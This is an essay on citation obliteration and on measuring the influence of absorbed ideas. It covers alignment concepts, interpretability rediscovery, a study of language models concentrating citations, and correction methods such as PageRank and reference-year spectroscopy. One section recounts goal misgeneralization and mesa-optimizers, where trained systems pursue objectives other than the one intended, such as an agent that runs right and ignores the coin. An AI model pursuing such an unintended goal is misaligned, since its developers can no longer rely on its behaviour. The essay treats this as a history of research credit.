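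Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a neural network. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that until mid-2023, researchers shared most of this work on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing it at all because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems. Outsiders can find and cite a blog post, but a remark in a private Slack group may influence just as many people, and only the group's members could trace a later paper back to it.

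### Methods that stay inside companies

A method can become standard inside AI companies before anyone has described it properly in public. The foreword to Lambert's textbook on RLHF explains how this happens. A few companies adopt a technique, one of them describes it in a single paragraph of a paper's methods section, and the people who made it work move on. A year later, another team needs four months to reproduce what an insider could have taught them in an afternoon.

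The foreword does not name the technique or the team, so readers can't check the pattern it describes against a specific case. ChatGPT is a more concrete example. Authors could cite the InstructGPT paper for ChatGPT's general method, but only OpenAI's brief announcement for the differences in data collection.

Who gets credit depends on how the second team learns the technique. If it starts from the published paragraph, it can cite that paper, which will then get credit for details it doesn't contain. If it hires somebody from the first company, the new employee brings the knowledge and there may be nothing to cite. If it works everything out alone, it has rediscovered the technique and doesn't need to cite anyone. A researcher couldn't use McCain's procedure to measure obliteration in any of these cases, because the procedure requires a source work and the details don't have one.

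Company policy adds to the problem. Transformer reports that around 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, mostly for things that might look bad, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. This single anonymous account shows only that some work stays unpublished. It is much harder to find out whether other people then used that work without credit.

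### Forum ideas in academic papers

When academic authors restate an idea from a forum in a later paper, anyone can check the paper's references. Goal misgeneralization is a well-documented example, and the academics who restated it gave credit.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors released "Risks from Learned Optimization" as a preprint and a series of forum posts. They warned that training might produce a model that pursues a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. They used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a model that searches for ways to achieve such an objective.

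In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) then produced a related failure in simple video games. In one game, they trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

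They also defined the failure formally. A program shows goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the new environment and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ is the program's sequence of states and actions. The left side is the probability of that sequence for an agent with some goal, averaged over possible goals, and the right side is its probability for a system that isn't pursuing a goal. In other words, the program fails but still looks as though it is trying to achieve something.

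Langosco and colleagues cite Hubinger's 2019 paper for the difficulty of predicting what objectives a trained system will have. They credit a later piece by Hubinger with the idea for one of their tests, a maze in which the reward is always in the same corner during training. They credit Matthew Barnett with the idea for another, in which a program that needs keys to open chests learns to collect keys for their own sake. They also acknowledge earlier public discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. They make a narrow claim to novelty, writing only that no previous "academic work" had focused on the problem.

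The name came later than the first version of their paper, which used "objective robustness failure". They took "goal misgeneralization" from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, who collected examples from a wider range of systems. Two later works use the term as well. One is *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote to explain alignment concepts to machine learning researchers. The other is *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The four works credit different sources:

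| Work | What it credits |
|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Hubinger and co-authors for the underlying concern; Hubinger and Barnett for two of the tests; Shah and colleagues for the name |
| Shah and colleagues | Hubinger and co-authors for mesa-optimization; Langosco and colleagues for the first examples |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues for goal misgeneralization |
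| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Shah and colleagues for goal misgeneralization; Hubinger and co-authors for the term "outer alignment" |

The two later works cite the 2022 restatements for goal misgeneralization, not the 2019 paper. If the 2019 paper is the source of the concept, these are indirect citations, and a reader can trace them back in one step. But it may not be the source. Hubinger and his co-authors were concerned with models that search for ways to reach a goal, whereas the later definition covers any system that behaves as if it had one. Ngo now considers the restatement a mistake, because "misgeneralization" implies that there is a well-defined correct way to generalize, and he thinks the real problem is that there isn't. If the restatement changed the idea this much, it is correct to cite only Shah and colleagues.

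This example can't show how often academic authors credit forums. The people who restated the idea were alignment researchers who knew the forum discussions and had good reason to mention them. A paper that took an idea from a forum without credit would be much harder to find, since its reference list wouldn't point to the forum.

### Rediscovery in interpretability research

Two groups can also arrive at the same idea independently, as happened with Jeffreys's approximation in quantum mechanics. The later group has then absorbed nothing from the earlier one, even if its papers clearly seem to owe the earlier group credit.

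Interpretability research on language models has produced many complaints of this kind. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about language by 2016 and had a popular workshop from 2018. Mechanistic interpretability started in computer vision, where Chris Olah coined the term, and moved to language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older group, argue that the newcomers often reinvented its methods. One example is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity.

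NLP researchers made the complaint publicly and sometimes sarcastically. Jacob Andreas wrote in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov objected that one paper had not engaged with about five years of work on its subject. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, the newer researchers replied that their detailed focus on mechanisms gave deeper insight into model behavior.

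None of these complaints is evidence of borrowing, and a word like "reinvent" suggests that the newcomers hadn't read the earlier papers. If Belinkov's objection is fair, references were missing, but the authors may not have known the work, may not have thought it relevant, or may have known it and left it out.

The field's history makes it quite plausible that researchers didn't know about earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them would have little reason to look further back. Many NLP researchers, in turn, didn't know about a community that published on forums and Discord. But separate venues don't prove that every resemblance was a coincidence. A newcomer could have learned an old method from a colleague who had read the NLP papers, and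 the resulting paper would look the same as an independent rediscovery.

Activation patching is a way to find out which parts of a model affect its answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some of its internal activity from one run into the other and see whether the output changes. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field attributed the technique to a paper from the same year known as ROME, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Because Nanda did cite a source, though a later one, this is closer to Merton's palimpsestic syndrome than to rediscovery.

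Some of the newcomers' work was new. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the discovery of induction heads as an advance on earlier work. Induction heads are components that work together to continue a repeated pattern, so a model shown "ABABA" predicts "B". Earlier studies had mostly described such components one at a time.

An obliterated source has had more influence than its citation count suggests, so it makes sense to add the missing references when measuring influence. But if someone rediscovered an idea independently, adding a reference would credit the first discoverer with influence they never had.

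### References chosen by AI systems

Language models now help researchers search the literature and draft reviews, so they increasingly affect which papers get cited. A paper that models consistently omit could miss citations from the start, even if it is useful. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang et al., August 2026) tested whether models consistently favor some papers over others.

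Alemohammad and colleagues collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one. For each of 120 prompts, a model was given 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most 10 of them. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, reassigned the years and hid the journals and citation counts, so the models couldn't favour a paper because it looked famous.

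If the models had chosen at random from the same panels, the 12 most-cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations, because chance alone gives some papers more citations than others. With the 11 models tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the top 12 received between 23.3% and 30.2%. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers were never chosen, though each had appeared about 30 times.

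The models also had similar preferences. A single underlying pattern accounted for about 70% of the variation, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. They tended to favour papers about core methods and theory over applied work. Because the models shared these preferences, even the best mixture of them kept about 55% of the average model's excess concentration.

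Eight human experts did only the selection part of the same task, choosing papers from 53 of the panels. Their 12 most-chosen papers received 18.9% of the citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance. The chance figure is higher here because there were fewer panels. On the same panels, the models gave their top 12 between 24.5% and 31.9%. The models also had to write, but the difference remained when Alemohammad and colleagues asked them only for a list.

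One expert completed 41 of the 53 panels, so the results are a weak basis for claims about experts in general. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that the test could have missed a shared preference among the experts up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's. It is also odd that the specialists' choices looked random, and they might well have concentrated their citations too if they had seen real names and journals. The firmer result is that models share a preference that doesn't depend on visible signs of status. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed when other models rewrote all the titles and abstracts, so they seem to depend on what a paper is about rather than on its wording. That doesn't rule out memory, because a model might recognize a well-cited paper from its content.

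The result depended on the limit of 10 references. In trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. The effect should therefore be strongest where space is short, as in journals that limit references.

Alemohammad and colleagues then repeated the exercise over 12 rounds with eight models from OpenAI and Google. After each round, they added the 120 papers a model had just written to the collection from which the next panels were drawn. By the last round, the original papers' share of all citations had fallen from 100% to 15.6%, coincidentally the same as the chance figure in the first experiment.

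Most of that fall results from the design. The 120 originals made up 8.3% of the final collection of 1,440 papers, so random choice would have given them about 8.3% of the citations. The models gave them nearly twice that, though perhaps only because the originals were better. When an original appeared in a panel, the chance that a model would cite it rose from 33% in the first round to 63% in the last, because it competed with fewer other originals, which the models also tended to cite. The models didn't replace older papers with newer ones written from them, as authors do when they cite a textbook instead of its sources.

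The study is good evidence that AI systems can concentrate credit on a few papers even when every reference is real and every paper has an equal chance of being seen. It doesn't test whether they cause the sources of standard ideas to go uncited. Alemohammad and colleagues chose papers with between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded the field's canonical works, and they counted which papers each model cited, not which ones it drew on. The models also had to cite something, whereas obliteration happens when an author decides that an idea no longer needs a reference. To test for that, researchers could give a model a draft that uses a standard idea, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, and record whether it adds the 1952 source, a later paper or nothing.

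## Estimating the influence of an absorbed idea

Researchers can correct a citation count for missing references in four main ways. They can count the papers that use an idea, pass credit back to the original source through the works that authors cite instead, look for the older works that a whole field draws on, or search for the method in code and training descriptions. All four find influence that an ordinary count misses, but their errors differ.

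### Counting the papers that use an idea

The most direct way to correct a citation count for an absorbed idea is to count every paper that uses the idea's catchphrase or cites one of its source works, counting papers that do both only once. This requires a known catchphrase, a list of source works and the full text of the literature. In the four physics topics that Meng and colleagues examined most closely, hidden citations (papers that use the phrase without citing a source work) made up between 34.6% and 65.8% of this total. At the upper figure, the corrected count is 2.9 times the citation count.

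An estimate should include papers that cite the source without using the phrase, especially for tools and data sets. Meng and colleagues noticed that authors often cite the paper behind a software package or galaxy survey to support a general point, without naming the package or survey. A search for the name alone would miss these papers.

The main error is to mistake a mention for use. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar error for citations while studying how many scientists use foundation models, which are large pretrained AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers collected about 522,000 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 such models. They had a language model read the sentences around each citation and decide whether the paper used the cited model, customized it or just mentioned it as background.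 Over five years, citations overstated adoption by 160%, which means there were 260 citing papers for every 100 that used or customized a model.

The language model made mistakes too. Its uncorrected classifications would have overstated adoption by 22% and customization by 124%, so Trišović and colleagues adjusted for its error rate. Someone counting the papers that use an alignment idea could make a similar correction by checking a random sample by hand. If a search finds 1,000 papers and 40 of a random 100 use the idea, the estimate is 400 papers, with a margin of error of about 100.

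Trišović and colleagues started from citations, so they missed papers that used a model without citing it, as well as papers that cited a model once as background and used it later without a reference. A researcher studying absorption would have to classify every mention, with or without a reference, and that requires full text. Meng and colleagues complain that commercial restrictions on full-text access are a major barrier to this kind of work.

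### Passing credit back to the source

The second correction needs only reference lists. When a paper cites a textbook that cites the source, the source gets part of the credit. According to *Citation Cascade and the Evolution of Topic Relevance* (2020), Ronald Rousseau was one of the first researchers to account for this indirect influence, in 1987.

Suppose again that 200 papers use a phrase, of which 80 cite its source, 70 cite another work and 50 cite nothing. If 60 of the 70 cite a work that itself cites the source, and the researcher passes back half of the credit for each, the corrected count is

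80 + 0.5 × 60 = 110

This recovers 30 of the 120 missing citations. The 50 papers that cite nothing still don't add to the total, and the choice of one half is arbitrary.

Klosik and Bornholdt (2013), in *The citation wake of publications detects Nobel laureates' papers*, extended the idea to chains of any length. They sorted all the papers that lead back to a source by the shortest chain of citations between them, and gave less credit for longer chains:

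score = (L₀ + αL₁ + α²L₂ + …) ÷ N

Here L₀ is the number of papers that cite the source directly, L₁ is the number that are linked to it through one other paper, and so on. N is the number of papers published after the source, which corrects for older papers having had more time to attract citations. The discount α is between 0 and 1.

To see how much the discount matters, take two invented papers from the same year. Paper A has 50 direct citations, 200 papers one step further away and 100 at two steps. Paper B has 120, 60 and 20. Before dividing by N, their scores are:

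| Discount α | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct citations only) | 50 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 155 |
| 0.9 | 311 | 190 |

Paper A moves ahead once α exceeds about 0.41. A researcher who favored a particular paper could probably find a discount that put it ahead.

Klosik and Bornholdt applied the formula to about 438,000 papers in the *Physical Review* journals. With α at 0.9, Richard Feynman's 1949 paper rose from 1,031st place to sixth, though it had only 206 direct citations. The paper introduced Feynman diagrams, the sketches physicists use to calculate how particles interact. Nobel laureates wrote or co-wrote 18 of the formula's top 25 papers, compared with four of the 25 most cited.

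That is encouraging, but the ten highest-scoring papers all date from 1957 or earlier. Either the old papers were more fundamental, or dividing by N does not fully remove the advantage of age. Either way, the method is unlikely to help much with an idea from 2017.

An earlier study of the same journals used PageRank, the formula with which Google first ranked web pages. In it, a paper divides part of its own score among its references, so a citation from an influential paper with a short reference list is worth the most. Chen, Xie and colleagues, in *Finding Scientific Gems with Google*, wrote the score of paper i as

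Gᵢ = (1 − d) × Σ(Gⱼ ÷ kⱼ) + d ÷ N

The sum is over the papers j that cite paper i, kⱼ is the number of references in paper j, and N is now the total number of papers. They set d at 0.5, so every paper passes on half its score.

One of their results illustrates recovered credit. In 1929 John Slater published what physicists now call the Slater determinant, a standard way to write the joint quantum state of many electrons. It is so common that hardly anyone who uses it cites the paper, which had 114 citations and ranked 1,853rd by citation count but tenth by PageRank. PageRank recovered the credit because some influential early papers did cite Slater. It could not have done so for an idea that spread through talks and never appeared in a reference list.

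PageRank also put a paper with three citations in the top 100. It described essentially the same model of cluster growth as a later, famous paper, which cited it and had only ten references. With d at 0.5, the famous paper passed on about 5% of its score to each reference. Chen and colleagues call the high ranking an apparent mistake, because the earlier paper seems to have missed what was interesting about the model. But it did describe the model first, and someone who thinks that Akrour and Wilson deserve more credit for RLHF might not object to its ranking. PageRank would, however, treat all the other references in the 2017 paper the same way, including Elo's book on chess ratings.

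Dividing the credit by importance instead of equally would help. *From Citations to Contributions* (Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh, 2026) starts with one unit of credit for each paper. A language model divides it among the paper's sections, then among their paragraphs, and then among the passages that discuss cited works. Each passage's credit is split equally among the works it cites, and some of it goes on to those works' own references.

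A test of this method used 17 connected machine learning papers. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, had six citations within the group, the most of any paper, but received 12.2% of the credit that passed between papers. A 2014 paper on machine translation had three citations and received 47.5%. Adding other papers to the group would change these shares.

Human experts also chose the four most foundational references in each of 50 papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched an average of 1.7 of their four choices. The experts often changed their choices after seeing what models had picked, so there was no fixed right answer.

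The method has a more serious fault when applied to absorbed ideas. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat a paragraph with no references as the paper's own contribution, so a paper that explains the Bradley–Terry formula without citing anyone gets the credit for it.

### Finding the years a field draws on

The first two corrections require the researcher to know the source already. Reference publication year spectroscopy, a name borrowed from the analysis of light, can suggest sources that nobody had thought to look for. Marx, Bornmann and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy*, describe the steps:

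1. Collect the papers in a field and extract all their references.
2. Count the references by the year in which the cited work came out.
3. Compare each year with the median for five years, made up of that year and the two on either side.
4. Find out which works cause the peaks, and ask experts what those works contributed.

If five successive years have 20, 22, 90, 25 and 18 references, the median is 22 and the middle year is 68 above it. Before about 1950, a peak like this usually comes from a single work.

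Marx and colleagues tried the method on 23,443 papers about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists first isolated in 2004. One peak was at 1859 and 1860, when Benjamin Brodie published work on graphite that a search of old papers for "graphene" would have missed.

A peak does not show that the old work led to the new one. The physicists who isolated graphene cited nothing older than 1981 in their first papers, and discussed the history only three years later. Citations of Brodie, and of two later papers on making graphite oxide, did not rise sharply until two years after the discovery. Chemists may have needed the old recipes by then, or authors may have been assembling a history for their field. Marx and colleagues concede that the method cannot distinguish a real root from a later reconstruction. They also list obliteration among the method's limits, because a work that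 nobody cites produces no peak.

A later version repeats the analysis for each year of citing papers, so a researcher can see a peak fade. *Citations* applied it to 3,777 articles in the journal *Scientometrics* and concluded that a 1965 paper by Derek de Solla Price "seems to have been obliterated by incorporation". The paper was still among the ten works cited most often in the journal, with 108 citations. A fading peak could also mean that authors had abandoned Price's idea, so a researcher would still need to count mentions of it.

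For alignment, the method would work best on the oldest sources. Papers on reward models might well produce visible peaks at 1952, for Bradley and Terry, and at 1975, for Goodhart. A peak at 2017 would be weak evidence of the influence of Christiano and colleagues, because *Attention Is All You Need* came out the same year.

### Looking for the method in code

Programmers sometimes cite papers in their code too. *From Academia to Software Development* (2019) searched code comments in seven programming languages and found that programmers cited papers mostly for algorithms, often ones from the 1990s and 2000s. But such references are not typical, according to *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers* (2020), which examined 20,000 repositories that contain them. The papers these repositories referred to most were also highly cited by academics, so counting references in code would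 mainly raise the totals of works that are already well known.

It would be better to search code for the calculation, such as the Bradley–Terry loss, whatever the programmer called it. The search would also find software that ranks search results with the same formula, and it might count thousands of copies of one library as separate uses. It would miss some of the most important users, because companies keep much of their training code private.

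Written descriptions of training can partly fill that gap. A report may describe all the steps of RLHF without using the term. A report may also use the term for training that leaves some of those steps out. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, uses "RLHF" to mean reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, without any new human labels. Its developers trained against the scores of a reward model that others had released. Whether this is still learning from human preferences depends on where that reward model's training data came from.

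### A count for technical reports

Recent technical reports on language models would be a good place to measure obliteration for RLHF, reward hacking and red-teaming, because they use these ideas and have little space for their history. Nobody seems to have published a count, so the strict and lenient rates for these reports are unknown.

*Rufus-Air* shows how much reading a single entry would take. The sentence that explains what "RLHF" means has no reference, and the reference shortly after it is for the borrowed reward model. This is an implicit citation only if no other use of the term in the report has a reference. The training prompts come from a public data set, HH-RLHF, so a simple text search would also count the data set's name as a mention of the method.

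Whoever does the count would have to choose the source works before starting. The 2017 paper is the obvious choice for RLHF, while reward hacking has several candidates. There is no agreed source for red-teaming, so only the lenient rate would be very informative for that idea.

A handful of reports would illustrate the procedure but could not establish a rate. If three out of five omitted the source, the strict rate would be 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 60 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 50% and 70%. These ranges hold only if the reports are independent, and a company may well reuse wording and references from one report to the next.

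### What happens with software

Researchers have counted missing references to software more thoroughly. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) cites a manual analysis of 90 biology articles in which only 31% to 43% of software mentions came with a formal citation. Larger studies found rates of 16% to 25%. These studies could count only software that authors mentioned, so the citation rate for all the software they used is probably even lower.

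Of the formal citations, 84% to 89% are to an article rather than to the software itself. Together, these figures imply that only about 2% to 7% of mentions cite the software directly. Van-Lane and colleagues object to citing the article alone because it omits people who joined the project after publication and doesn't tell readers which version the citing authors used. For an idea, though, a citation to the article is what one would want.

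Authors did not routinely cite software in the past, so most uncited mentions of it are not obliteration. Habit and inconvenience alone can lead authors to mention software several times as often as they cite it, so a similar gap for RLHF would not prove that authors considered its source too well known to cite.

The paper, published in October 2026, came out of a workshop that NASA funded in April. It proposes remedies for each group involved:

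- Journals should adopt and enforce rules on citing software, with help from volunteer reviewers who check the references. Van-Lane and colleagues think editors and publishers could change habits faster than anyone else.
- arXiv could check each new preprint and flag any software that the text names but the reference list omits.
- Developers should archive each version with a permanent identifier and include a file that tells users how to cite it.
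- Researchers should get short instructions and tools that produce a correct reference from inside the program they write in.
- Funders and universities should accept other evidence of use, such as mentions, downloads and the number of other programs that depend on the software.

Van-Lane and colleagues call these proposals hypotheses and want someone to track whether they work. They also see a role for AI tools that list the software a project used and draft the references, with a label showing which ones a person has checked.

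The arXiv check would be the easiest to adapt to ideas, since a program could flag "RLHF" just as it flags the name of a package. But a package has identifiable developers, whereas someone would have to decide which paper to credit for RLHF, and the whole field could end up citing the default suggestion. For "red-teaming", there would be no paper to suggest. Many of the added references would also be made out of habit and tell readers little. Even for software, Van-Lane and colleagues exclude general tools such as operating systems and compilers, and ask authors to consider whose work was materially important to the results. By that standard, a paper that mentions RLHF once in its introduction probably needs no reference for it.

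### What a corrected count cannot settle

Even a perfect count of everyone who uses an idea would not measure how much difference its source made, because somebody else might have had the idea soon afterwards. Suppose that 100 papers use a method in its first year, 400 in its second and 1,000 in every later year, and that without the source the same growth would have started one year later. After three years, 1,500 papers have used the method instead of 500, so the source accounts for two-thirds of the use. After five years, the totals are 3,500 and 2,500. The difference is still 1,000 papers, but that is now 29% of the total.

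On this view, the more inevitable an idea was, the more a corrected count overstates its source's influence, and the overstatement grows every year. It could be large for RLHF, given the independent work of Böhm and colleagues. But nobody knows how much later the idea would have appeared without its source, and having an idea earlier can change what people work on.

Dividing credit among several sources raises a similar problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues point to the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every possible order of arrival. Suppose idea A alone would have produced a result worth 4, idea B alone 2, and the two together 10. A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6. B adds 2 if first and 6 if second, so its share is 4.

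The Shapley value is easy to calculate once its inputs are known, but those inputs include the values of papers that nobody wrote. To divide the credit for InstructGPT, one would need to know how good it would have been without the 2017 paper, without the work of Akrour and Wilson, and without both. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave up on the Shapley value for this reason and used the structure of the finished paper instead. That structure shows how much of the text an author gave to each source, which may be very different from how much the author needed the source.

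A paper may also use a term without using the idea behind it. Reading the papers helps, but two careful readers of *Rufus-Air* could disagree about whether its method is still the idea from 2017.

### If mentions earned credit

Counting mentions works fairly well at present, partly because authors gain nothing from being mentioned. Meng and colleagues found that other researchers usually supply an idea's catchphrase, so a widely used name is reasonable evidence that people found the idea worth naming.

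If universities began to reward mentions, authors would have a reason to coin a name for every small variation on a method, put it in the title and repeat it in all their later papers. Readers already have trouble telling whether "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" mean the same thing, and more competing names would add to the confusion. This would be an example of Goodhart's law. Excluding mentions by the people who coined a name and their co-authors would remove the crudest abuse, but groups of colleagues could still promote one another's terms.

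Researchers may not lose much reputation when their ideas are absorbed, which also weakens the case for rewarding mentions. Meng and colleagues compared foundational papers with similar numbers of explicit citations, using a measure of authors' prominence that relies less on raw citation counts. Among papers with fewer than about 3,000 citations, those with more hidden citations tended to have more prominent authors. This does not prove that colleagues notice uncredited use, since prominent authors might simply attract more mentions. But it suggests that a committee could learn much of what it needs by asking specialists whose ideas they use.
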